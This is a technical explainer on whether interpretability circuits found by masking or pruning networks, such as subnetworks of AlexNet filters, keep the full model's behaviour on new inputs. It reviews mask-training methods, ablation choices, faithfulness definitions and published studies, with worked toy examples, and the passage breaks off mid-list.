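# Do Subnetworks Found by Masking Keep Their Behaviour on New Inputs?

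## How a mask picks out part of a network, and what it can get wrong

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and they stay fixed after training. The intermediate results, called activations, change with the input. A neuron adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In image networks, a filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the picture and detects the same pattern at every position. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also contain attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another's, and layers of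 ordinary neurons, usually called MLP layers.

A trained network may have many millions of weights and use them for many different behaviours. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out which computation inside the network produces each behaviour. One common method is to pick a behaviour, search for a small set of parts that suffices for it, and switch off the rest. The remaining parts form a subnetwork, or circuit, which may be small enough for a person to read. Researchers hope it explains how the full model produces the behaviour.

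However, the search uses only a limited number of examples. A subnetwork that behaves just like the full model on those examples may behave differently on other inputs. Drift is this difference, whether in outputs or in internal activations.

### The mask and its objective

The trained network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of all its weights. A mask m is a list of zeros and ones of the same length, and the subnetwork is f(x; m ⊙ θ), where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. A weight with a one keeps its value, and a weight with a zero is set to zero. This notation follows *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (Savarese, Silva and Maire, 2019), which aimed for smaller networks and so trained the weights along with the mask. For interpretability, the weights have to stay frozen, because a subnetwork with new weights would be poor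 evidence about the old ones. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024), for example, finishes training the language model BERT on its task and then adjusts only the mask.

The finest masks have one entry per weight, but an entry can also cover a group of weights. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) let all the weights of a neuron or filter share one entry, so the mask keeps or removes the whole unit. Bhaskar and colleagues use one entry per attention head and one per MLP layer.

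The search for a mask then minimises

L(m) + λ · (number of ones in m).

The loss L measures how badly the subnetwork does on the fitting set, the examples used to choose the mask. The constant λ is the penalty for each part the mask keeps. At the best mask, removing any single remaining part would raise L by at least λ.

Researchers choose what L measures. It can compare the subnetwork's answers with the correct labels or with the full model's predictions. Bhaskar and colleagues do the latter using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. L can also measure the response of a single neuron inside the network. In *Subnetworks and Superposition*, an undated course paper from Brown University, Anand, Foster and Pandiarajan reward a mask when one chosen neuron responds strongly to one group of images and weakly to the others. In every case, the objective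 shapes the mask only through the quantity L measures, and only on the fitting set.

Trying every mask to find the best one is hopeless, because d entries allow 2^d masks, which is already more than a billion for 30 entries. Machine learning usually uses gradient descent instead, which computes how the loss would change if each number moved slightly, then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient descent can't adjust mask entries this way because they can only be zero or one. Deriving each entry from an adjustable score s by the rule "one if s is positive, otherwise zero" doesn't help either. Moving s from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the mask unchanged, so the rule's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

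### Making the mask trainable

Both of the usual remedies let the mask take values between zero and one during training and push it towards the ends.

Continuous sparsification, the method of Savarese and colleagues, replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve. Each mask entry becomes σ(βs), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function and β controls how steep the curve is. Take two parts with scores 0.1 and −0.1. At β = 1 their mask values are 0.525 and 0.475, and gradient descent can still move either of them up or down. At β = 20 the values are 0.88 and 0.12. At β = 200 they differ from one and zero by about two billionths. β starts at 1 and grows exponentially during training. Anand and colleagues, working with frozen weights, raise it from 1 to 200, multiplying by the same factor after each pass through the data. The penalty is λ times the sum of the soft mask values. After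 training, the jump rule turns each score into exactly zero or one. This matters because a mask value of 0.6 would shrink a weight to 60 per cent of its size, and the search would then be changing the weights.

The steepening also makes decisions hard to reverse. Once β is large, the curve is flat except very close to s = 0, so a part whose s has moved clearly to one side of 0 gets almost no gradient to bring it back.

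Hard-concrete gates, from Louizos and colleagues, use chance instead of a schedule. Every part has a trainable number log α, and on each training step its gate takes a random value as follows:

1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/t), where t is a fixed temperature. A low t makes values near 0 and near 1 common.
3. Stretch s from the interval (0, 1) to a slightly wider one, say (−0.1, 1.1).
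4. Clip the result: anything below 0 becomes exactly 0, anything above 1 exactly 1.

With log α = 0 and t = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.2 gives s = 0.059, which stretches to −0.029 and clips to 0, so the part is off for this step. A draw of 0.5 gives a half-open gate, and 0.8 gives a fully open one. Only log α is learned. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the temperature and the ends of the interval as constants that fix the shape of the distribution. The penalty is λ times the sum of the probabilities that the gates are not zero. A simple formula gives each probability, which is about 0.77 at log α = 0 and about 0.14 at log α = −3. Because the probability changes smoothly with log α, gradient descent can optimise it, even though individual gates reach exactly zero.

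After training, each gate is computed without the noise, as the stretched and clipped value of σ(log α). This value can fall between 0 and 1 (it is 0.5 when log α = 0), so Bhaskar and colleagues apply a threshold to make every gate 0 or 1. Savarese and colleagues object that all methods of this kind train a network with random gates, which differs slightly from the final network. They report better pruning without the randomness. However, they compared methods for compressing networks with trainable weights, so their results don't show which method describes a frozen network more accurately.

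*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas. It computes a noisy sigmoid value for each part, rounds it to zero or one when running the network, and uses the slope of the unrounded value when computing gradients. The network therefore always runs with a mask of zeros and ones, but the gradient is only approximate.

An older method, still in use, scores each part of the network and keeps the few with the highest scores. One popular score, SNIP, is |w · ∂F/∂w|, the absolute value of a weight times the slope of the quantity of interest F with respect to that weight. It estimates how much F would change if the weight were set to zero. A similar score, ActGrad, uses activations instead of weights, and a third, FORCE, recomputes SNIP repeatedly as the network shrinks. These scores take less compute than a learned mask because they need no training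 run, but the researcher must fix in advance how many parts to keep. With a learned mask, that number depends on the trade-off between the loss and λ. A slope also describes only the effect of small changes, and Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that it can misjudge how much a component matters overall in a strongly non-linear model.

Papers differ in what they mean by a subnetwork's sparsity. Anand and colleagues report subnetworks with "3%-7% sparsity", meaning that 3 to 7 per cent of the parts remain. Bhaskar and colleagues define sparsity as the share pruned away, so a subnetwork at 70 per cent sparsity keeps 30 per cent. The two definitions give the same size at 50 per cent, but a subnetwork with 5 per cent sparsity is nearly empty under the first and nearly intact under the second. The fraction kept is therefore a clearer way to report size.

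### A mask that is perfect on its fitting set

Suppose a unit in the full model computes ReLU(a + b − c), where a, b and c are signals from three earlier parts. Suppose also that b equals c on every example in the fitting set. Then b and c cancel, so a mask that keeps only a gives the right answer on all of them.

| Input | a | b | c | Full model | Only a kept | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
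| Fitting | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fitting | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fitting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Held-out | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Shifted | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Shifted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When b = 0, c = 1 and a is at least 1, the subnetwork's output is too high by 1. In the last row, the unit is inactive in the full model but active in the subnetwork.

The search would find this mask because of its objective, not by bad luck. With squared error as the loss, keeping all three parts and keeping only a both give zero loss, but the penalty is 3λ for the first and λ for the second. The smaller mask therefore has the lower objective for any positive λ, until λ is so large that keeping nothing gives a lower value still. Training a soft mask can easily lead to the same result. If the mask values for b and c fall together, the two signals keep cancelling at every step,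 so the loss never rises and the penalty pulls both values down to zero.

Ranking by gradient fails on the same unit in a different way. The average SNIP scores over the three fitting examples are 2 for a and 3 each for b and c, because removing either b or c alone would have a large effect. Keeping the two highest-scoring parts therefore leaves b and c, and the output is zero on every example. Unlike the learned mask's failure, this one is visible on the fitting set.

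More examples of the same kind would not reveal the mistake in the table either. Held-out inputs are new examples drawn in the same way as the fitting set, so if b always equals c in examples drawn that way, the subnetwork passes on a thousand of them as it did on three. Held-out inputs catch a different mistake, where b and c matched by accident in a small sample but differ in, say, a tenth of the wider population. Catching the mistake in the table requires shifted inputs, which differ in kind from the fitting set, so that "a" and "a + b − c" give different answers. Choosing them requires some idea of what the mask may have left out.

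Something similar happens in real language models. The post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* describes masks fitted to sentences with two names of opposite gender, which the model has to complete with "him" or "her". In these sentences, matching the gender of the first name gives the same pronoun as taking the opposite of the second name's gender. The search often kept only the second rule, although the full model must have been using the first. A reader commented under the post that, more generally, a search in a big enough network can find sets of important parts whose removals cancel out.

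### What replaces a missing part

Multiplying a weight by zero removes it, which leaves little else to decide. When the mask covers whole components, such as attention heads, the later layers still take input from each of them, so the researcher has to choose a value to replace each masked component's activation. This replacement is called ablation.

If a component's activations on three inputs are 10, 12 and 14, zero ablation replaces each with 0, and mean ablation replaces each with their average, 12. Resample ablation replaces an activation with the value from another input, so 14 might replace 10. Many researchers pick that other input by hand so that it differs from the original in one crucial respect, such as a name. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is not inherently a neutral value. In this example, the later layers never received anything near zero from the component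 in training.

The three choices also remove different information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the examples and preserve what is constant, while zero ablation deletes both. The paper illustrates this with a tiny transformer built by hand to compute what share of the characters so far are x's. One connection matters only because it carries the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Removing that connection does no harm under resample ablation, but it does under zero ablation. Which circuit is correct therefore depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

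Researchers disagree about which replacement is fairest. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) treats zero ablation as the more aggressive option, because all components of a transformer read from and write to a shared running sum, so a zero from an irrelevant component can disrupt a relevant one in a later layer. Yu and colleagues defend zero as the strictest test because substituted activations often retain traces of the original input. Their point applies to replacements from a closely matched input but not to a fixed average, which carries no information about the particular input, though it may well carry information about the task.

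Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm from ablation that are often conflated. Ablating a component deletes information, as intended, but the replacement value can also make later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or unlike anything in training. They call this second effect spoofing. To reduce it, they search for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. For the typical component of the language model GPT-2-small on one grammatical task, using that constant did about a ninth of the damage that replacing it with zero did.

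In the a, b, c example, zero and mean ablation give the same result, because b and c have the same average and the averages cancel. This makes the mask look better than it is, as does resampling b and c together from one other example. Resampling them from two different examples reveals the problem. With b = 1 and c = 4, the first row of the table gives ReLU(2 + 1 − 4) = 0 instead of 2, so the mask does badly on its own fitting set.

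### Three claims about a subnetwork

A paper's report that a subnetwork "works" may mean that the subnetwork gives correct answers (good task performance), that it gives the same answers as the full model, including the wrong ones (output faithfulness), or that the parts kept perform the same function in the subnetwork as they did in the full model (mechanistic faithfulness).

Suppose the full model gets 90 questions out of 100 right. A subnetwork that gets 95 right has better task performance but cannot be fully output-faithful, because its answers must differ from the full model's on at least five questions. A subnetwork that also gets 90 right could still disagree with the full model on 20 questions, if its ten errors fall on questions the full model gets right.

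Some researchers want the subnetwork to behave differently from the full model. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, start with trained image classifiers that rely on shortcuts, such as telling camels from cows by the desert behind them. They freeze the weights and fit a mask with a loss that breaks up the groupings these shortcuts produce inside the network. The resulting subnetwork is a useful classifier because it does better on images where the shortcut misleads, but by design it is a poor guide to how the full model decides.

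If a subnetwork is meant to explain a model, doing the task better than the full model is a warning sign. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) explicitly distinguishes how well a circuit does the task from whether it replicates the model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, scores the two separately. The first score rewards finding parts that help with the task. The second rewards closeness to the full model, which also requires finding the parts that hurt performance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, gives the second score's best value as 0, meaning no difference from the full model.

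The vocabulary is not settled. Yu and colleagues use "functional faithfulness" to mean accuracy on the task, although they fit their masks to the full model's answers. They also object to comparing the circuit's probabilities for every possible next word with the full model's, since a circuit for one task should be allowed to differ from the full model on everything else. That seems fair, so a claim of output faithfulness should specify which outputs it covers as well as which inputs.

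Mechanistic faithfulness is harder to establish, because different computations can produce the same outputs. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same ordered list and no one can tell from the list which one ran. His informal note is about transcoders, small networks trained to imitate a layer of a larger one, but the problem also applies to masks. The layer in his toy model computes absolute values. When one data point made up 5 per cent of the training examples, the transcoder developed a special feature for that point, though nothing in the original layer treated it specially. Olah worries that such a substitute mechanism may generalise differently on unfamiliar inputs.

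The unit in the table has the same defect. Its activation represents a + b − c in the full model but only a in the subnetwork. These values are equal on the fitting set, so inspecting either the activation or the output there would not reveal the change. Shifted inputs reveal it in this case, but they are not guaranteed to do so in general. The post *how far can observation take us*, from a series on choosing between rival circuits, found that comparing inputs and outputs could not single out one subcircuit, even well beyond the training distribution.

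## Subnetworks that reproduce one image feature in AlexNet

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has five layers of filters, and each filter after the first layer combines the outputs of many earlier ones. In *Pruning for Interpretable, Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) asked how much of the network a single filter depends on. They switched off parts of the trained network, left the remaining weights unchanged, and checked whether the filter still responded to images as before.

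They switched off kernels. Each filter beyond the first layer has one kernel, a small grid of weights, for each filter in the previous layer. The filter slides each kernel over the corresponding earlier filter's responses, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. Each kernel therefore connects two filters, which makes it a natural unit for a diagram. Earlier researchers had explained a car detector in another network using three kernels, which arrange windows, wheels and car bodies in space. Hamblin and colleagues point out that a filter has hundreds of other kernels, and that ignoring them may leave a much poorer detector. They wanted to measure that loss and follow the connections all the way back to the image.

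### Scoring the kernels

Write f(x; θ) for the filter's response to image x. The problem is then to choose a mask m that minimises

Σᵢ |f(xᵢ; θ) − f(xᵢ; m ⊙ θ)|, with at most κ parameters kept.

The sum runs over the fitting set, and the fixed budget κ replaces the penalty λ. The objective compares the subnetwork with the full model on each image, so it measures how closely the subnetwork reproduces the filter's response, not whether the network classifies the image correctly.

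Hamblin and colleagues approximate the answer by scoring each kernel with ActGrad, SNIP or FORCE, the three slope-based scores introduced earlier, and keeping the highest-scoring kernels.

ActGrad scores a kernel using its activations. If the kernel produces activation a at some position, setting a to zero changes f by roughly a · ∂f/∂a, where ∂f/∂a is the slope of f with respect to a. For example, an activation of 3 with a slope of 0.5 gives an estimated change of 1.5. The kernel's score is the average absolute value of this estimate over all positions in its output.

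SNIP scores a kernel by averaging |w · ∂f/∂w| over its weights. Each weight acts at every position, so ∂f/∂w adds up its effects across the whole image before SNIP takes the absolute value. If a kernel's only weight raises f by 3 through one position and lowers it by 3 through another, SNIP gives the kernel a score of 0, while ActGrad gives it 3. The kernel isn't needed for this image, but the two effects may not cancel on another image.

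FORCE recomputes the SNIP scores as the network shrinks, because removing a weight can have a different effect once thousands of others are gone. Hamblin and colleagues used ten rounds, with the number of kernels shrinking by the same factor each time. Going from 12,864 kernels to 13 this way means dropping about half of the remaining kernels in each round. They warn that errors may build up, because each round approximates the result of the previous approximation. FORCE would not solve the problem with the a + b − c unit from the previous section, because its first round would drop a, the part with the lowest score.

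### The main test

Hamblin and colleagues ran the test on two versions of AlexNet, the standard model and one they had fine-tuned with a penalty that pushes whole kernels towards zero. The fine-tuning reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, from 56.55 to 53.03 per cent. In each model they picked 60 filters at random, 20 from each of the last three convolutional layers. For each filter, they computed the scores from its average activation on 2,000 ImageNet images, two per category, and then pruned to 13 levels, keeping between 99 and 0.1 per cent of the kernels that could influence the filter. At each level they reported the absolute value of the Pearson correlation between the subnetwork's responses and the full model's.

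ActGrad generally did best on the standard model. On the fine-tuned model the three scores performed about equally, although FORCE gained up to about 0.08 in correlation at the smallest sizes. All three beat a baseline that kept the kernels with the largest weights.

They then used ActGrad on all 896 filters in those three layers. In the fine-tuned model, nearly every filter kept a correlation above 0.99 with half of its kernels removed. With a fifth or less of the kernels left, the correlation varied widely between filters, though for a few it stayed high even at 0.1 per cent. Filter 56 in the third layer (conv3:56), which has 12,864 kernels feeding into it, tolerates heavy pruning. One version of the paper shows it with 210 kernels, and a later version reduces it to 13.

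Such a small circuit is an exception. In the fine-tuned model, 6 per cent of the circuits that kept 1 per cent of their kernels had no unbroken path from the image to the filter. Among circuits that kept 0.1 per cent, 81 per cent had no such path. A disconnected filter gives the same output for every image, so the correlation is undefined, and Hamblin and colleagues counted it as zero.

The test, as described, used the same 2,000 images to score the kernels and to evaluate the result, so it had no held-out inputs. This probably matters little at half size, since the scores are averages over many images and the method has no training loop that could memorise them. It could matter more when the method picks 13 kernels out of 12,864, because the selection could then depend on which images happened to be in the sample.

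Rare images are a bigger gap. Researchers often decide what a filter detects by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. ImageNet has roughly 1.3 million training images, so a random sample of 2,000 would contain, on average, fewer than one of a filter's top 300. A subnetwork could match the filter closely on ordinary images and still fail on the ones that activate the filter most.

### What absolute correlation leaves out

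Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It ignores changes of scale and offset, and its absolute value also ignores sign.

| Subnetwork's responses | Difference from the full filter | Absolute correlation | Summed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | Ten times too strong | 1 | 90 |
| 101, 102, 103, 104 | Raised by 100 | 1 | 400 |
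| 4, 3, 2, 1 | Order reversed | 1 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | Last two swapped | 0.8 | 2 |

The last subnetwork has the smallest summed change, which is the quantity Hamblin and colleagues set out to minimise, but it also has the lowest correlation. A complete reversal is unlikely after mild pruning, and ordinary signed correlation would detect it. Changes of scale and offset are much more likely, because removing kernels removes some of the terms the filter adds up.

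An offset can also change what the filter appears to detect. Suppose the full filter gives −2, −1 and 3 on three images before the ReLU, so the next layer receives 0, 0 and 3. A subnetwork that gives 1, 2 and 6 before the ReLU correlates perfectly with the full filter, but the next layer now receives a positive value for all three images instead of only the third.

### Separating terriers from metal cylinders

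Some filters are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to two or more apparently unrelated kinds of input. Hamblin and colleagues suspected that such a filter might contain a separate circuit for each kind. Anand and colleagues pursue the same idea with learned masks instead of scores.

To find candidates, they took the 300 image patches that activated each filter most strongly, at most one per image, recorded how the whole layer responded to them, and clustered those responses. A filter was a candidate if its patches fell into separate groups even though it responded strongly to all of them.

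Conv5:9, a filter in the last convolutional layer of the fine-tuned model, had two clusters, one of terrier faces and one of metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues started from a general circuit for this filter, which kept half the kernels and had a correlation above 0.999 with the full filter. They computed ActGrad scores separately on each cluster and pruned the general circuit in two ways, to 70 sizes between about 50 and 0.5 per cent of the original kernels.

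For this experiment they replaced correlation with relative deviation, the change in response as a share of the general circuit's average response. If the general circuit's average response is 20 and the subcircuit is off by 3, the deviation is 0.15. This measure detects changes of scale, offset and sign. However, it compares the subcircuit only with the general circuit, which they had compared with the full filter by correlation alone.

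Each subcircuit preserved the responses to its own cluster down to small sizes, but its responses to the other cluster deviated much earlier in the pruning. The terrier subcircuit lost the response to cylinders while keeping the response to terriers, and the cylinder subcircuit did the reverse. The smallest pair of subcircuits that stayed within a deviation of 0.15 on their own clusters shared most of their first-layer kernels, which detect simple edges and spots, but diverged in later layers. A second filter, conv5:161, split in the same way into subcircuits for monkey faces and written text.

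Hamblin and colleagues also tested whether any two sets of images would produce separate circuits, because each circuit is pruned to suit its own set. They pooled the terriers and cylinders, split the pool at random into two halves, and fitted a subcircuit to each half. These two subcircuits used largely the same kernels, and each did about as well on the other half as on its own.

They intended this as a control, but it also works as a held-out test. Both halves come from the same pool, and each subcircuit's scores came only from its own half. A subcircuit's deviation on its own half is therefore its error on the fitting set, and its deviation on the other half is its error on held-out inputs. The two curves overlap, so the choice of kernels didn't depend on which terriers and cylinders were in the fitting set. This is better evidence of generalisation than the main test provides, though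 it covers only one filter and its strongest responses.

Testing only on images that produce strong responses misses one kind of drift. For example, a filter might compute ReLU(p − q), where p comes from kernels that detect terrier-like faces and q from a kernel that responds to cats. On terriers q is 0, so the cat kernel's ActGrad score is also 0, and pruning removes it. On a cat image with p = 4 and q = 5, the full filter then outputs 0 but the subcircuit outputs 4. Neither the test on the other cluster nor the random split could reveal this, because an image on which the full filter outputs 0 can't be among its 300 strongest. Testing the subcircuit on images where the full filter outputs 0 would reveal it.

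### Fitting a circuit to a single shape

Simple drawings let researchers change one property at a time and see where a subcircuit stops working. Hamblin and colleagues first tried this with the filter conv4:53. The images that activate it most strongly all show concentric circles. They fitted one subcircuit to a drawing of a large circle and another to a drawing of a small one. A later version of the paper uses pieces of shapes to study a circle detector, including corners, which inhibit the filter.

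| Fitted to | Tested on | Does the subcircuit keep the response? |
|---|---|---|
| A large or small circle | The circle of the other size | Much less well |
| One arc | Arcs of other sizes | Yes |
| One arc | The arc rotated | No |
| One corner | The corner turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | Yes, it stays inhibited |

Each row describes a mask fitted to a single image. The arc subcircuit fails when the arc is rotated, but the corner subcircuit still works after quarter turns. Hamblin and colleagues suggest that this is because a corner consists of two lines, and shifting one of them can turn the corner by 90 degrees. For example, if a vertical line rises from the left end of a horizontal one, sliding it to the right end produces the same corner after a quarter turn. A filter applies the same kernels at every position, so a subcircuit that has kept detectors for these two lines will also respond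 to them after such a shift.

The same reasoning would explain the failure on arcs. Rotating an arc changes the slant of its edges, which sliding cannot do. If this is right, the subcircuit generalises to any images its remaining kernels can process, whether or not a person would see them as similar to the original.

The results for size are harder to reconcile, since whole circles separate by size and single arcs do not. They therefore don't support a general claim that a circuit for curved shapes does or doesn't carry over to new sizes. The drawings also lack the textures, backgrounds and overlapping objects of real photographs, where a missing inhibitory kernel could matter more often.

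### Tests on new photographs

Later work from the same laboratory tested circuits on proper held-out images. In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extracted a circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 category output units. They scored the connections on training images and found that four images per category were enough for a stable ranking. They used another 20 per category to decide how far to prune, then tested the finished circuits on 30 new ones.

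In the test, the circuit's output replaced the output of the corresponding unit in the full network. Andrade and Konkle counted how often the network then recognised that category correctly, and subtracted its false alarms. The circuits averaged 47.5 per cent, compared with 52.3 per cent for the full network. They kept roughly half of the connections. (The paper gives their "sparsity" as 45.3 per cent, which could mean the share kept or the share removed.)

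Andrade and Konkle also encountered the offset problem. Pruning can shift all of a unit's activations up or down, so they trained the output unit's bias to correct for it. Their result therefore applies to the circuit together with this one refitted number. Without it, a circuit might have ranked images correctly but produced outputs that were too low to exceed those of the other 999 units, or that exceeded them too often.

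Their score measures task performance, which can differ greatly from faithfulness. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a conference abstract by Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) on the same approach, reports that pruning often raised the score above the full network's. The median peak was 188 per cent of the baseline, with 13.3 per cent of connections left. Andrade and colleagues suspect that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes some of the interference. A circuit that scores so much higher than the full network cannot be reproducing the full network's mistakes.

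Some definitions would still call it faithful. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits in a newer type of image model. It requires only that a circuit's task performance fall no more than a small amount below the full model's, so a circuit that outperforms the full model always passes.

A more recent method, from *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits* (Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez, 2026), prunes positive and negative connections separately to try to preserve the balance between excitation and inhibition. Its 1,000 circuits use 6 per cent of the network and are 2 per cent more accurate than the full model. That is much closer to the full model's accuracy than the earlier peak, but the circuits and the full model may still get different images right.

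The closest counterpart to the terrier experiment that uses held-out images is *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025). In it, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues split polysemantic filters in ResNet-50, an image classifier with many more layers than AlexNet. One of these filters responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. They make a copy of the filter for each concept and delete the incoming connections that matter mainly for the other concept, leaving all earlier layers intact. They then subtract a third copy, which keeps only the connections that belong to neither concept, so that those connections are not counted twice.

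Hesse and colleagues chose the deletions on ImageNet's training images and measured the results on its validation images. Across all the filters they split, the two copies gave 114 and 125 per cent of the original response to their own concepts, and −9 and −21 per cent to the other's, so the separation carries over to new photographs. Both copies respond more strongly to their own concepts than the original did, a change in size that correlation could miss. This means that the deleted connections had, on balance, been reducing that response.

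Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, also separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons, and can assign a new image to the nearest circuit. They judge the separation by using another model to measure how similar the images in each group are, without running a pruned network. Hesse and colleagues do run the separated filters, but only on images from the two classes in question where the original filter matters enough to the classification. This leaves untested whether the clock copy stays inactive on photographs that did not activate the original filter.

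## Learned masks that isolate one meaning of a neuron

Hamblin and colleagues found the terrier and cylinder subcircuits by scoring each kernel on how much it affected the response to one group of images. The response to the other group weakened as a by-product. Anand and colleagues made this weakening part of the goal by training a mask so that a polysemantic filter would respond strongly to one group of images and weakly to the rest.

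Their paper is an undated student project for *Advanced Topics in Deep Learning*, a graduate-level course at Brown University. It is not peer-reviewed, and they judge most of its results by eye from plots. It matters here because they reported drift in their own subnetworks.

### From clusters to a mask

A filter that responds to both dogs and porcupines might detect something the two have in common, or it might combine two separate detectors. Anand and colleagues reason that a mask should be able to keep one response and remove the other if the computations are separate, but that this should be very hard if both responses come from the same computation.

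They looked for candidate filters in a version of AlexNet with sparse weights, using much the same method as Hamblin and colleagues. For each filter, they took the images that activated it most strongly and clustered the layer's responses to them with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points without a preset number of groups. Several filters in what they call layers 6, 8 and 10 had more than one cluster. This numbering evidently also counts the steps between AlexNet's five layers of filters, so layer 10 is the last of the five.

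They then trained a mask on the frozen weights by continuous sparsification, raising the steepness β (which they call temperature) from 1 to 200 as described earlier.

The loss is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for yes-or-no questions. For one image it is

−[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 if the image belongs to the chosen cluster and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the filter's activation z converted to a number between 0 and 1. The paper doesn't spell out the conversion, but the usual choice is the sigmoid, p = σ(z). The loss is low when the filter's activation is high on the chosen cluster and low on all the other images in the fitting set. The usual penalty on the size of the mask comes on top.

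### Dogs and stripes

Unit 255 of layer 10 had one cluster of dogs and one of stripes. In the full model, the activations for the two clusters overlapped. With the dog mask, they separated into two distributions, and the activations for dogs were higher.

The learned masks consistently kept between 3 and 7 per cent of the network. Anand and colleagues report that ActGrad, SNIP and FORCE stopped being effective below 10 per cent, though they don't define "effective" with a number. The learned mask and FORCE separated the distributions the most, as they did for two other units in layer 10 and one in layer 8.

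This comparison favours the learned mask because it was trained to separate the clusters and then judged on how well it separated them. FORCE wasn't designed to separate the clusters but did so about as well, so the learned mask's clearest advantage is its smaller size.

The paper also doesn't say whether the plotted images were held out from the fitting set, and it has no control like the random split Hamblin and colleagues used. A separation loss makes that control more important. Nearly two million weights feed into a filter in AlexNet's last layer, and if each has its own mask entry, the search fits all those entries to perhaps a few thousand images. A mask trained to raise the filter's response to a random half of the dogs and lower it for the other half should fail on new dogs. If it could still separate the two halves it was trained on, then separating dogs from stripes on the fitting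 set would be weak evidence that the network computes the two separately.

As a second check, they started from random noise and generated images that excite the filter as strongly as possible. The images for the stripe subnetwork seemed to show more alternation, as hoped, but most of the images also had large white spots. They suggest that the small clusters or the small fraction kept might have caused the spots.

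The paper acknowledges in its discussion that the procedure "sometimes meaningfully alters activation behavior" for examples outside the fitting set. It doesn't measure how often this happens or how large the changes are, and it doesn't specify which images are affected.

### Why a separation loss allows drift

The loss does not include the full model's activations. If a dog input has an activation of 4 in the full model, its cross-entropy with the sigmoid is 0.018 when the subnetwork's activation is also 4, and 0.0025 when it is 6. The loss keeps falling as the activation rises, so training always favours higher activations for dogs. A loss that compares the subnetwork's activation z_sub with the full model's activation z_full, such as |z_sub − z_full|, would be lowest at exactly 4.

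In an invented example, a filter adds a fur signal F and a stripe signal S, then subtracts a wool signal W, which is weak on dogs and strong on sheep. The fitting set contains a dog and a striped pattern, but no sheep.

| Image | F | S | W | Full filter | F and W kept | Only F kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Striped pattern | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sheep | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

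The full filter gives 4 for both the dog and the striped pattern. Keeping only F separates them perfectly, but the filter now gives 5 for the sheep, more than the full filter gave for the dog.

Training would arrive at this mask, which keeps only F. The cross-entropy summed over the dog and the striped pattern is 0.696 with only F kept and 0.711 with both F and W kept, and the smaller mask also incurs the penalty λ once instead of twice. Keeping only F gives the lowest total of cross-entropy and penalty until λ reaches about 0.69, above which an empty mask gives a lower total. If the loss were the change in the dog's activation instead of the cross-entropy, dropping W would add 2 to the total, so training would keep W as long as λ was below 2.

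W is active on the dog, so the fitting set contains evidence that W matters, but the separation loss favours removing W because W lowers the activation. The cat kernel in the previous section was inactive on every terrier, so terriers alone could never have shown that it mattered.

Adding sheep to the fitting set as an example of "not a dog" would fix this case, because keeping only F would then incur a penalty of about 5 on the sheep. This works because the full filter's activation for sheep was already low. If the full filter gave 3 for wolves, adding wolves as "not dogs" would push their activation below 3, which is also drift. With more negative examples, the mask is fitted to lower the activation on more images, but the fitting still doesn't use the full filter's activation on any of them.

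A loss can also specify how a subnetwork should behave outside its target without making it copy the full model. *Composable Sparse Subnetworks via Maximum-Entropy Principle* describes small networks trained to classify a chosen set of classes accurately and to remain uncertain about all others. This would discourage a confident wrong answer about a sheep if sheep were not among the chosen classes. However, the researchers chose this uncertainty, and the full model may have been quite certain about the same inputs.

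### How to measure the drift

Anand and colleagues had what they needed to measure the effect, since they could run both the full model and the subnetwork on any ImageNet photograph. The basic quantity is the difference z_sub − z_full for each image, and what counts as drift depends on the kind of image:

- On held-out dogs, the difference should be close to zero.
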